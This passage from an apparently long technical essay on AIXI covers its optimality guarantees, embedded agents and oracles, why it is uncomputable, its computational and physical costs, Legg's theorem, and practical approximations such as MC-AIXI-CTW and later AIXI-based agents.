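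Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every agent has this property, even one that does nothing. The guarantee therefore doesn't distinguish AIXI from other agents, although it might seem safer because it doesn't mention a prior. For a rival to beat an agent, the two must choose differently after some history. A computable environment can reproduce that history, then give a reward of 1 forever after the agent's choice and 0 forever after the rival's. The rival does worse in that environment, so it doesn't do at least as well as the agent in every environment.

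A third kind of guarantee concerns long-run performance. *Universal Intelligence* reported a proof that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can. The condition is needed because no agent can do this in every computable environment, since in some a single early mistake reduces reward forever. Leike and Hutter accept a version of the result for environments where the agent can see the current state and can always reach any other, provided that it looks further and further ahead. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a proof by Lattimore and Hutter that, outside such classes, every deterministic agent, including AIXI, fails in some computable environment, where its expected reward keeps falling short of the best possible by nearly a quarter of the full range, however long it runs.

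Extra exploration would reduce the effect of a bad prior. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp that sometimes explores even when it calculates that exploring is not the best choice. Its average shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks to zero on any reference machine. But Leike and Hutter doubt that anyone should want an agent to meet this standard. BayesExp has to try actions that it believes are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by falling into a trap where its actions make no difference, since all of them are then equally good.

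Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the dogmatic prior relies on an unnatural machine. Their theorems leave open whether AIXI would behave well on a machine chosen in good faith, but they rule out a guarantee that covers every machine, like the one Solomonoff induction has. A good definition of "natural" could fill this gap, but the best-known attempt failed. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the calculation never settles on a stable ranking. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which describes the best agent only for a given choice of machine.

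### Worlds that contain the agent

AIXI assumes that its environment is computable, but AIXI itself is not, so its hypotheses exclude any world that contains AIXI, as Genewein and colleagues point out. The equation also places the agent outside the world, connected to it only by actions, observations and rewards. Every later "max" in the equation assumes that the agent will still choose perfectly. A hypothesis can describe a world that ignores the agent's actions, but not an event that changes how the agent chooses, such as damage to its hardware.

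The same gap causes trouble when two such agents meet. To be sure of learning to predict each other, each needs the other's behaviour among its hypotheses, a condition called a grain of truth. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) explains why adding the missing hypothesis doesn't work. If agent 2 adds agent 1's behaviour to its list of hypotheses, its beliefs change, and so may its best behaviour. The new behaviour may be missing from agent 1's list, and adding it may change agent 1's best behaviour too. The list has to include the agents that reason with it from the start. Earlier researchers had found such a list for agents that still treat themselves as separate from the world.

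Meulemans and colleagues remove the separation between agent and environment. Their agent's hypotheses are programs for whole universes, each of which produces the agent's actions as well as its observations and rewards. The agent therefore also predicts its own behaviour, and its actions are evidence about what similar agents will do.

This changes its behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so it is the rational choice in standard game theory. But if the players are identical copies in identical situations, they will make the same choice, so the only possible results are 3 points each or 1 point each. An embedded agent that recognises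 this will cooperate.

Philosophers disagree about whether that is rational. Causal decision theory compares actions only by what they would cause, and one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Evidential decision theory recommends the action one would be most pleased to learn one had taken, which here is cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues defend evidential decision theory for embedded agents. They also show that the universal prior leads agents to expect some similarity between agents, because a universe is simpler to describe if its agents share parts of their programs. If describing each of two identical agents takes 1,000 bits, a program for their universe can store the description once and use it twice.

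The problem of the missing hypotheses can be solved with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer in general. Given a history, the oracle answers whether the probability that the next bit is a 1 is greater than one half. The probability comes from a universal mixture of programs, which may also consult the oracle. This definition is circular, so the oracle's answers could have contradicted one another, but a consistent set of answers provably exists. The resulting list of hypotheses includes every computable universe and universes containing agents that predict with the oracle. Such agents learn to predict one another, and each ends up acting almost optimally according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs reflect the true similarities between the agents only under further conditions.

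Genewein and colleagues say that this theory addresses AIXI's inability to see itself as part of the world or to consider other AIXIs. That is fair within the mathematics, but the solution assumes an oracle that nobody could build. All agents that use the oracle must share the same prior, and each may consult it only a limited number of times per action, so they can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. An older construction, the reflective oracle, allows different priors and unlimited planning, but it can assign arbitrary predictions to programs that never finish. Meulemans and colleagues also warn that anything they define with the Solomonoff prior may depend on the choice of reference machine.

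## What the idealised agent costs in computation

AIXI's definition sets no limit on computing time. Some of its calculations would never finish on any computer, and versions of AIXI with a time limit still need far more operations than any real machine could perform.

### Why no program can compute AIXI

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Suppose a checking program could do this. A programmer could then write a new program that runs the checker on the new program's own code, then loops forever if the answer is "it finishes" and stops if the answer is "it never finishes", so either answer would be wrong.

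The halting problem makes Solomonoff induction uncomputable, as it does Kolmogorov complexity. A computer can add up the weights of the programs that have already printed the data, but it can't determine which of the others eventually will.

No program can reproduce Solomonoff's predictions. If one could, a second program could run it at every step and print whichever bit had the lower probability. Solomonoff's method would then lose at least about 1 bit at every step of a computable sequence. But its total log loss on any computable sequence is finite, so the first program can't exist.

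Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI can only be approximated from below, by increasingly powerful systems. For the universal prior, "from below" means precisely that the running total of the weights never falls and gets as close to the true value as anyone likes, although nobody can tell how close it is at any point. A prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so it can rise or fall. If the programs found so far have a total weight of 8 for a 0 and 2 for a 1, the probability of a 0 is 0.8. If a slow program with a weight of 10 then turns out to fit the data and continue with a 1, the probability of a 0 drops to 0.4.

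*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) calls a quantity limit computable if some program can output a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right value. The paper describes such a program as an anytime algorithm, because a user can stop it at any time and take the latest guess. The guess will be close to the right value if the program has run long enough, but the user can't know how long that is. Solomonoff's predictions are limit computable. Hutter claimed the same for AIXI's actions in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, but admitted that the guesses would settle far too slowly to be directly useful.

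Leike and Hutter showed that this claim was too optimistic. If two actions have exactly the same value, which one has the higher estimate may keep changing, so the program may switch between them forever. Accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best avoids this. With an infinite horizon, Hutter's original definition counts only the rewards from environments that never stop producing observations. Testing whether a program will keep producing observations forever is even harder than testing whether it finishes. Leike and Hutter solved this by also counting the rewards that an environment gives before it stops. With both changes, AIXI is limit computable.

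Correcting Solomonoff's prior for programs that stop printing can make it harder to compute. Predictions rescaled to make up for these programs are still limit computable. But Leike and Hutter (2015) found, in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, that no anytime algorithm exists for the prior that results from removing the programs altogether.

The uncomputability comes from not knowing the environment. If an agent has an exact, computable model of its environment, an ordinary program can find an action within any chosen margin of the best one, though the program may take an extremely long time to run.

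### Levin search and the speed prior

The obvious remedy is to limit how long each program may run. Leonid Levin published the basic technique, now called Levin search, in 1973 for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a number. It runs all programs side by side and gives each $n$-bit program a $2^{-n}$ share of the time. If an $n$-bit program would produce a correct answer in $t$ steps, the search finds an answer within about $2^n t$ steps.

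Levin search is as fast as the best program for the job up to a constant factor of $2^n$, where $n$ is the program's length in bits. If the program has 20 bits and takes a million steps, the search needs about $10^{12}$ steps, or 17 minutes at a billion steps per second. For a 60-bit program that takes equally many steps, the search needs about 36 million years.

Jürgen Schmidhuber applied a similar idea to prediction in 2002 with the speed prior, which penalises slow programs as well as long ones. Doubling a program's running time halves its weight. Running for a million steps therefore reduces a program's weight about as much as 20 extra bits of length would under the universal prior.

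This makes the speed prior computable. All the programs that need more than $T$ steps have a combined weight of at most about $1/T$, so a computer that stops after $T$ steps makes an error no larger than that. The calculation is still slow, because a string of $n$ random bits has a total weight of only about $2^{-n}$ or less, and this method needs well over $2^n$ steps before the error is small compared with that weight.

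The two priors can give very different weights to the same program. Hutter gives the example of messages encrypted with RSA, a widely used code that anyone could break by finding the prime factors of a very large number. A program that does this is short, so AIXI needs very little data to learn to read the messages. But it is also extremely slow, so the speed prior gives it almost no weight. Hutter deliberately separated the amount of data an agent needs from the amount of computation, and he regards this as one of the insights that made an elegant theory possible. The speed prior removes that separation by giving fast programs a higher probability of having produced what we observe.

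### How planning multiplies the cost

An agent also has to plan. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* works out the cost of running AIXI's equation with only those programs that have at most $l$ bits and take at most $t$ steps. Each decision takes about

$$|\mathcal{A}|^h\,|\mathcal{O}|^h\cdot 2^{l}\cdot t$$

steps, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions, $|\mathcal{O}|$ is the number of possible observations (including their rewards), and $h$ is the number of cycles the agent looks ahead.

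An agent with 10 possible actions and 10 possible observations has 100 combinations per cycle, so looking ahead 10 cycles produces $100^{10}=10^{20}$ branches. A supercomputer that performs $10^{18}$ operations a second could visit every branch once in 100 seconds. Looking ahead 15 cycles would take it about 30,000 years.

The agent also has to work out the probability of each branch it visits, using every program on the list. There are about $10^{15}$ programs of 50 bits. If each runs for 1,000 steps, a single decision with 10 cycles of planning takes about $10^{38}$ operations.

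Hutter called this agent practically useless even if the factor of $2^l$ didn't matter. He guarantees only that it outperforms agents that search every branch using one fixed model. In chess, such an agent would examine every line of play without shortcuts, and it would play very badly in a reasonable amount of time.

### AIXItl

Hutter therefore designed a different agent, AIXItl, which runs complete decision-making programs instead of building a tree of possible futures. The programs do any planning themselves. Each one outputs an action and an estimate of the total reward to come, and AIXItl takes the action of the most promising program. The user sets three limits: $l$ bits for each program, $t$ steps per cycle, and $l_P$ bits for each proof.

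1. Generate every string of $l_P$ bits, and keep those that are valid proofs that a particular program never overestimates its reward.
2. Discard any of these programs that have more than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program for up to $t$ steps, and set the estimate to zero for any program that doesn't finish.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate.
5. Receive the next observation and reward, and return to step 3.

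Without the proofs, a program could win every time by outputting a huge number. The true value is the expected reward under AIXI's own mixture of environments, which is uncomputable but can be approximated from below, so a program can output a partial total that is provably not too high. Setting the other estimates to zero is safe only if rewards are never negative. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) drops this condition, since only AIXItl needs it.

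AIXItl considers only programs of length at most $l$ that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. Each program estimates its own future reward, and AIXItl accepts it only if a proof of length at most $l_P$ shows that it never overestimates. Hutter proved that, judged by these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program it accepts. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (December 2000) gives the computation time as order $2^l\cdot t$ per cycle, plus order $l_P^2\cdot2^{l_P}$ to check the proofs beforehand.

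If programs have up to 100 bits, or about 12 characters of text, and run for a million steps, each action takes about $10^{36}$ operations. The supercomputer in the planning example would take 40 billion years to compute one action, roughly three times the age of the universe. AIXItl's preparation before its first action takes even more operations, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program. With proofs of 1,000 bits, the preparation takes about $10^{307}$ operations.

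Hutter also lists weaknesses of AIXItl that are unrelated to speed. AIXItl does not use a program that chooses excellent actions if there is no short proof that the program's estimates are sound. It may also switch programs in the middle of a task. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's chess game, which is usually harder than playing one's own from the start.

### What physics allows

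Faster computers would reduce these times, but physics limits how much faster they can become. By Landauer's principle, published in 1961, erasing one bit of information must release at least $k_BT\ln 2$ of energy as heat, where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, this is about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules. A search that erased one bit for every program of up to 200 bits would release as much energy as the Sun does in about 750,000 years. In principle, a computer that erases nothing could avoid releasing this heat.

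In 1962 Hans Bremermann calculated that no computer can process more than about $1.4\times10^{50}$ bits per second for each kilogram of its mass. He derived this speed limit, called Bremermann's limit, by combining Einstein's formula for the energy in matter with quantum theory.

*Computational capacity of the universe* (Seth Lloyd, 2002) uses a more recent theorem, which limits a system with energy $E$ to $2E/\pi\hbar$ operations per second, where $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$. For one kilogram of matter, the limit is $5.4\times10^{50}$ operations per second, four times Bremermann's figure. *Is the Universe roughly-tuned for computing?* (2015) describes a one-litre "ultimate laptop" that runs at this speed on about $10^{31}$ bits.

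Lloyd then applied the theorem to the observable universe. He estimated its energy from the average density of matter, converted the energy into a maximum number of operations per second, and multiplied by the age of the universe. He concluded that the universe can have performed at most about $10^{120}$ operations, on $10^{90}$ bits. His method ignores factors such as $2\pi$, so the result could easily be ten times too high or too low. He estimated that all the computers built by about 2001 had performed no more than $2\times10^{31}$ operations in total, while *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* gives about $10^{30}$.

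### Counting programs

Lloyd's figure of $10^{120}$ operations, or about $2^{398.6}$, limits how far blind enumeration can get. There are $2^{n+1}-1$ programs of $n$ bits or fewer. If testing each one took a single operation, the universe could have tested every program of up to 397 bits and about half of those with 398 bits. A 398-bit program is about 50 bytes, the length of a short line of text.

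The table repeats the calculation for smaller amounts of computation. The first row uses the largest estimate for a training run that the research organisation Epoch AI had published as of September 2025. Lloyd counts elementary logic operations, and a single arithmetic operation in a training run requires many of them.

| Source of computation | Operations | Program length at which they run out |
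|---|---|---|
| One very large training run | $5\times10^{26}$ | 88 bits (11 bytes) |
| All computers up to 2001 | $2\times10^{31}$ | 103 bits (13 bytes) |
| A perfect one-kilogram computer in one year | $1.7\times10^{58}$ | 193 bits (24 bytes) |
| The universe so far | $10^{120}$ | 398 bits (50 bytes) |

Each doubling of the computation adds only one bit, so the fourfold yearly growth in training computation that Genewein and colleagues report would add two bits a year. At that rate, a training run would reach the limit for the entire universe in about 155 years. A tenfold error in Lloyd's estimate would change the number of bits by only about three.

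One operation per program is far too low an estimate, because a program needs at least one step for each symbol it prints, and some short programs run for a very long time. Lloyd points out that $10^{120}$ is also the minimum number of operations a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe. The laws of physics might fit into a fairly short program, but running it once for the universe's whole history would use all $10^{120}$ operations.

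In other ways, the sum is too pessimistic, because it assumes a search that tries programs one after another without learning from the failures. Each step in training a neural network instead calculates which way to move every weight. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each, and OpenAI found good values for them by trying only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

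What a 50-byte program can do also depends on the programming language. In Python, a line of fewer than 50 characters can read a file and print its words in alphabetical order, because the language has built-in routines for reading and sorting. With a good library, a reference machine could likewise fit many more useful programs into 50 bytes, but somebody would have to write the library first, so the search would no longer start from nothing.

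### Legg's theorem

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg proved that no short program can predict nearly as well as Solomonoff induction if it has to learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity. If such a program existed, researchers might discover it by reasoning, without needing to enumerate anything.

Legg's standard is lenient. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, and it may use unlimited time, memory and data. Even so, a computable predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must itself have a complexity of at least about $n$:

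$$K(p)\ge n-c,$$

where $p$ is the predictor and $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $n$ or $p$.

The proof uses the same trick that shows that Solomonoff's predictions are uncomputable. For any predictor, there is a program that runs it at each step and prints the opposite of its prediction. The predictor then gets every symbol wrong, and the program is only slightly longer than the predictor. A 500-bit predictor therefore fails completely on some sequence with a complexity of not much more than 500 bits. A predictor that guessed at random would still be right only about half the time.

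Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than $n$ bits is enough. It contains a number $h$, the count of programs of up to $n$ bits that print forever. The predictor runs all these programs until $h$ of them have printed enough symbols, then predicts with one that matches the data. Eventually only the programs that print forever will have printed enough, so the predictor never waits for one that has stopped. Writing down $h$ takes about $n$ bits, so nearly all of the predictor is an answer to the halting problem, which it could not have learned from the data.

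The theorem doesn't prevent a simple predictor from learning some very complex sequences. For example, if a sequence is a billion random bits followed by endless zeros, a program that always predicts 0 will be right about every symbol after the first billion. More importantly, Legg proved that one short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to reach the $n$th symbol, beyond some point. The predictor can fail only on sequences that are extremely slow to compute, since by the 400th symbol $2^n$ already exceeds Lloyd's estimate of how many operations the universe could have performed.

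Legg's theorem therefore does not rule out a short general algorithm for any world we are likely to meet, but his own example of one is far too slow to use. To predict the symbol after the first 100, it runs every program of up to 100 bits for $2^{101}$ steps, which takes about $10^{61}$ steps in total. Legg suggested limiting the computation available to both the predictor and the source of the sequence, but acknowledged that this would be much harder to analyse.

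He also found that, for any fixed set of axioms, nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to a given level of complexity once that level passes a certain limit. If such a proof existed, a short program could search for it and print the predictor it described. That program would be a short description of the predictor, but predictors that general have no short description. Legg estimated that the limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and machine. He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour", and that the same applies to agents, because they have to predict their rewards.

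This is a weak argument for scaling. The code that trains a large network is short, and making the network larger changes little more than a few numbers in that code. The trained network can be very complex, but most of that complexity comes from its data. Legg's theorem applies to a learner's complexity before it has seen any data, so it restricts the training code for a large network just as it restricts any other short program.

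### Whether the cost makes AIXI useless

Critics of AIXI in online debates argue that its computational requirements make the whole theory empty. They say a direct approximation might be unable to model anything useful even on an ideal computer made of all the matter in the universe. In their view, a definition of intelligence must be usable for building an intelligent machine.

Defenders reply that nobody proposes to run AIXI. Engineers get a good enough answer to an integral by adding up a finite number of slices instead of infinitely many. In the same way, knowing what perfect prediction and planning would look like could help people design something that needs less computation. Defenders also think that AIXI turns a vague problem into the much clearer one of predicting sequences, where anyone can measure progress.

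The critics reply that splitting a problem into parts achieves little if one part contains all the difficulty. In a parody of the defenders' reasoning, they note that it is easy to write a loop that goes through every possible brain until it finds that of a particular dead person. Bringing back the dead would then only require making the loop more efficient.

The comparison with integrals makes AIXI seem easier to approximate than it is. Engineers know roughly how much the error shrinks when they double the number of slices, but an anytime algorithm for AIXI gives no indication of how close it is. The parody is unfair to AIXI because nobody could tell whether the loop had found the right brain or come close, whereas researchers can use log loss to compare two imperfect predictors and keep the better one, even though neither is close to Solomonoff's.

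Leike and Hutter proposed that an ideal agent must at least be limit computable, because a model that no anytime algorithm can approach would be useless as a guide to practical research. AIXI meets this standard only if near-optimal actions are good enough. The standard is low because it places no limit on the time required.

AIXItl needs too much computation to run on anything but toy problems. Better hardware won't make blind enumeration practical, since even a computer made from the whole universe could get only as far as 50-byte programs. This doesn't show that general intelligence itself requires vast resources, because the human brain runs on about 20 watts. Nor does it count against programs that replace enumeration with a guided search or a narrower set of hypotheses, although these lose AIXI's guarantees and have to be evaluated by testing.

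Hutter wrote that he had reduced the problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions", and conceded that this might look like moving the problem to a different level. He never claimed to have a practical solution, and he thought it would almost certainly be very difficult to remove the factor of $2^l$ without giving up universality.

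## Attempts to build the idealised agents

An agent that runs on an ordinary computer has to leave out most of the programs that AIXItl would try. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng et al., 2009; final version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2011) presented the first practical agent of this kind. Hutter was a co-author, as was David Silver, who later led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo.

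Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, approximates AIXI directly, keeping the structure of AIXI's equation but replacing the two parts that no computer can carry out. It replaces the sum over all programs with context-tree weighting (CTW), a prediction method from data compression. For planning, it replaces exhaustive search with Monte Carlo (MC) tree search, which samples possible futures at random and had already worked well in computer Go.

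### One decision by MC-AIXI-CTW

In one test problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Opening the door with the gold gives the agent a reward of 10, and opening the door with the tiger gives it −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time.

Suppose the agent has heard the tiger once, behind the left door. Opening the right door would earn $0.85\times10-0.15\times100=-6.5$ on average. If a second listen also points to the left, the tiger is there with probability 0.97, and opening the right door would earn about 6.7 on average. The agent should therefore accept the penalty for listening again.

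MC-AIXI-CTW starts with none of these rules and has to learn them from a stream of bits. Each cycle has 11 bits, with 2 for the action, 2 for the observation and 7 for the reward. The agent predicts the observation and reward bits one at a time, using roughly the last 96 bits as context.

Its hypotheses are suffix trees. A suffix tree looks at the latest bit, then perhaps at the one before it, and so on until it reaches a rule for the next bit. A small tree might have one rule for when the last bit was 1, another for when the last two bits were 1 and then 0, and another for when both were 0. The agent learns each rule by counting. If $a$ zeros and $b$ ones have followed a context so far, the probability of another 1 is

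$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1},$$

which is 0.5 at the start and 0.875 after three ones and no zeros.

Since the right tree is unknown, the agent averages over all of them, as Solomonoff induction averages over programs. A tree whose shape takes $n$ bits to describe starts with a weight of $2^{-n}$. If the depth limit is 3, the small tree takes 5 bits and starts with a weight of 1/32.

Even at a depth limit of 5 there are 458,330 trees, but the agent never has to list them. For each context $s$, it stores one number, $P_s$, the mixture's probability for all the bits that have followed that context:

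$$P_s=\tfrac12\,P^{\text{count}}_s+\tfrac12\,P_{0s}\,P_{1s}.$$

The first term uses the counts for $s$ alone. The second looks one bit further back and splits $s$ into two longer contexts, $0s$ and $1s$. At the depth limit, only the first term remains. A new bit affects only the contexts that match the latest bits, so with a depth limit of 5 the agent updates six contexts instead of 458,330 trees. With a limit of 96 it updates about a hundred contexts, although the number of trees has more than $10^{28}$ digits.

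The agent then uses these predictions to plan:

1. Starting from the present situation, choose an action to try in imagination.
2. Draw an observation and a reward at random from the mixture's predictions.
3. Repeat until the imagined history reaches a situation that is not yet in the search tree, and add it.
4. Choose random actions from there to the horizon, which is five cycles in the tiger problem.
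5. Add up the rewards, update the average result of every action along the path, and start again.

In step 1, the agent prefers actions that have done well or that it has rarely tried. It picks the action with the highest value of

$$\bar V+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{n}},$$

where $\bar V$ is the action's average result scaled to lie between 0 and 1, $T$ is the number of visits to this situation, $n$ is the number of times the search has tried the action, and $C$ is a constant that the user sets. Suppose $C$ is 0.5 and the search has visited a situation 100 times. An action with an average of 0.60 after 90 tries gets 0.71, and one with an average of 0.50 after 10 tries gets 0.84, so the search tries the second one next.

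When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the best average result. It needed 25,000 simulated futures and 10.6 seconds per decision to play the tiger problem almost perfectly.

### What the substitutions give up

AIXI can learn any computable pattern, but a suffix tree can learn only patterns that depend on a limited number of recent bits. For example, a very short program can describe an environment that gives a reward whenever the cycle number is a perfect square, so AIXI would learn it quickly. A suffix tree couldn't learn this pattern, because it can't count and the gaps between squares soon become longer than its memory.

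Solomonoff induction has a bounded total error in every computable environment, but Veness and colleagues could prove such a bound for the mixture of trees only for environments that some tree in the mixture predicts well.

Suffix trees also generalise badly. A rule that depends on 20 recent bits can have about a million contexts, and the agent has to learn each one separately, even if many of them mean the same thing. Veness and colleagues admitted that it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound.

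The search examines far fewer futures than exhaustive planning would. In the largest test, a version of Pac-Man, there are 4 actions and 65,536 possible observations per cycle. Planning four cycles ahead exhaustively would mean considering over $10^{21}$ branches, even ignoring rewards, whereas the agent usually sampled 500 futures. Given the model, the search would find the best plan up to its horizon if it had unlimited samples, but with few samples it can miss a good plan that random play rarely finds.

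AIXI has the attractive feature of exploring whenever the information is worth more than the reward it gives up to get it. A short horizon also undermines this, because the search doesn't include benefits that come after the horizon. Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent act at random with a probability that slowly fell. With their settings for the tiger problem, that probability was still 36% in the 10,000th cycle.

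Combining an imperfect predictor with a planner creates a further problem, because the planner looks for high predicted rewards and so tends to find actions about which the predictor is too optimistic. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, measures how bad this can get. Let $\eta$ be the predictor's extra log loss during training, in bits, compared with the ideal mixture. In some environments the extra prediction error can then be of the order of

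$$\kappa\,\eta\,2^{K(\mu)},$$

where $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment and $\kappa$ measures how much more often the planner visits some situation than the training data did. If the environment takes 20 bits to describe and $\kappa$ is 100, the factor in front of $\eta$ is about 100 million.

That is a worst case. For total rewards between 0 and 1, Suwandi also proves that the error in a plan's predicted value is at most

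$$\delta+\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,c\,\eta},$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that the plan leads somewhere it visits more than $c$ times as often as the training data did. With $\eta=0.01$, $c=10$ and $\delta=0.05$, the error could be as large as 0.24. Random exploration reduces the danger, since it produces data about actions that the planner would otherwise avoid.

### Test results

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine problems. The table lists the resources it needed for optimal or nearly optimal play on eight of them.

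| Problem | Cycles of experience | Imagined futures per decision | Seconds per decision | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze with no useful observations | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Mouse looking for cheese in a small maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger, where the agent must stand up before opening a door | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
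| 4×4 grid with no useful observations | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses against random moves | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker, which uses three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The scores are hard to interpret without knowing what is possible. In the tiger problem, listening until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other, then opening the other door, earns about 1.08 per cycle on average. The score of 1.12 over 5,000 test cycles is what that policy could earn with a little luck. In noughts and crosses, winning every game in three moves would earn 0.67. In Kuhn poker, the best possible average against this opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056.

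Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI-CTW with U-Tree, which uses statistical tests to decide which parts of its history matter, and Active-LZ, which predicts with a method related to the one behind zip files. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on every problem where they competed. Active-LZ learned much more slowly and couldn't play noughts and crosses in a reasonable time. U-Tree often did well, but its tests were so slow that it completed only 50,000 cycles in two days. No public version of U-Tree existed, so Veness and colleagues wrote their own and tuned its settings for each problem.

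MC-AIXI-CTW's memory, horizon and exploration rate were also chosen separately for each problem. This is normal practice, but it means the results don't show one fixed agent mastering all the problems, as AIXI would.

Most of the tests also required little planning. When Veness and colleagues replaced tree search with a simpler method that only averages the rewards from random futures after each possible first action, the scores hardly changed on most problems. On the extended tiger problem, however, the average score fell from 3.97 to −0.97, because the agent has to listen while sitting, stand up and then open a door. Tree search helps when a task needs a sequence of steps, but only one of the eight tasks tested this properly.

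Pac-Man, which has about $10^{60}$ possible states, was much harder. The agent had to move through a 17×17 maze with four ghosts, and it received only 16 bits about nearby walls, food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, and it improved with more experience and more search. But it didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. Its 96-bit memory covered fewer than four cycles of 26 bits each, which may explain the erratic behaviour.

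### Deep Q-networks

Two years after the journal version appeared, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Their deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play seven Atari video games from screen images and the score. It beat earlier learning methods on six of the games and an expert human player on three. A larger study in *Nature* in 2015 used the same network design and settings for 49 games. After 50 million frames of training per game, the network achieved more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. Silver co-authored both papers, and Veness and Legg co-authored the second.

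DQN chooses actions without modelling its environment or planning. Its network receives the last four screens and estimates the total future reward for each action, counting later rewards less. After each move, a training program compares the estimate for that move with the reward the agent received plus the network's estimate for the next situation, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes acts at random.

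The two agents' scores don't show which is better because the papers have no task in common. The closest match is between Ms. Pac-Man, one of the 49 Atari games used to test DQN, and the Pac-Man variant used to test MC-AIXI-CTW. DQN reached only about 13% in Ms. Pac-Man, on a scale where random play is 0% and the human score is 100%. But DQN's input showed the whole maze, while MC-AIXI-CTW received only 16 bits of local information. The games also award points differently, and DQN's results were reported as total score per game, while MC-AIXI-CTW's were reported as average reward per cycle.

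The methods differ in the inputs they can handle. DQN's input of four 84×84-pixel screens contains about 226,000 bits at 8 bits per pixel, while MC-AIXI-CTW's 96-bit memory would hold twelve of those pixels. A suffix tree treats two pictures that differ in one relevant pixel as separate contexts, whereas a neural network can respond to both in much the same way. The 2015 DQN network did this with about 1.7 million weights, roughly a hundred-thousandth as many as GPT-3. However, it lacked AIXI's explicit uncertainty about which world it is in, and it had no way to calculate that listening for a tiger is worth the penalty.

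### Later direct approximations

Several groups widened the range of environments that MC-AIXI-CTW can learn. The most ambitious test was in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022). The trees in its agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, branch on yes-or-no questions about the whole history rather than on the latest bits. A question might concern the infection rate in part of a population, or how often the agent has recently chosen a certain action.

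They used it to control a simulated epidemic on a network of 1,133 people, built from email records. Each person could be susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, and had one of three levels of immunity, so the network had more than $10^{1222}$ possible states. The program ranked people by how central they were in the network. At each step the agent could do nothing, vaccinate one fifth of the ranking, or quarantine everyone from the top of the ranking down to a chosen point, up to the whole population. The agent lost points for positive tests and interventions, and earned a large reward for ending the epidemic.

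The agent learned to end the epidemic. It quarantined people almost all the time when vaccines were weak, but when they were strong it mostly vaccinated and used quarantine at well-chosen moments. It never learned that vaccinating the same person more than twice is useless, and Yang-Zhao and colleagues thought its behaviour might be optimal in only one experiment. Two older methods based on decision trees did not improve.

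This is the largest task on which a direct approximation has clearly succeeded, but the agent had a lot of help. The researchers gave it 1,489 candidate questions, and a separate program selected the useful ones. When they used a standard selection method instead, the agent learned nothing. They also didn't test a neural network on the same problem, so the experiment doesn't show that this approach is the best way to control an epidemic.

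Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023), in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, point out that all earlier approximations of AIXI had to choose from a fixed set of models, and that more data can't help if none of the models is good. Their agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, lets a person add models while it is running. It weights each model by its total log loss and assigns a new model the agent's own loss so far, so a good model can quickly become dominant even if it is added late. For example, if the agent's loss is 100 and an old model's is 105, the new model enters with $e^5$, or about 148, times the old model's weight, assuming equal starting weights and the simplest settings.

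Yang-Zhao and colleagues call this the richest direct approximation of AIXI so far, and it adapted well in their own epidemic tests. But it depends on people to come up with the right hypothesis, which is the hardest part of what AIXI is meant to do.

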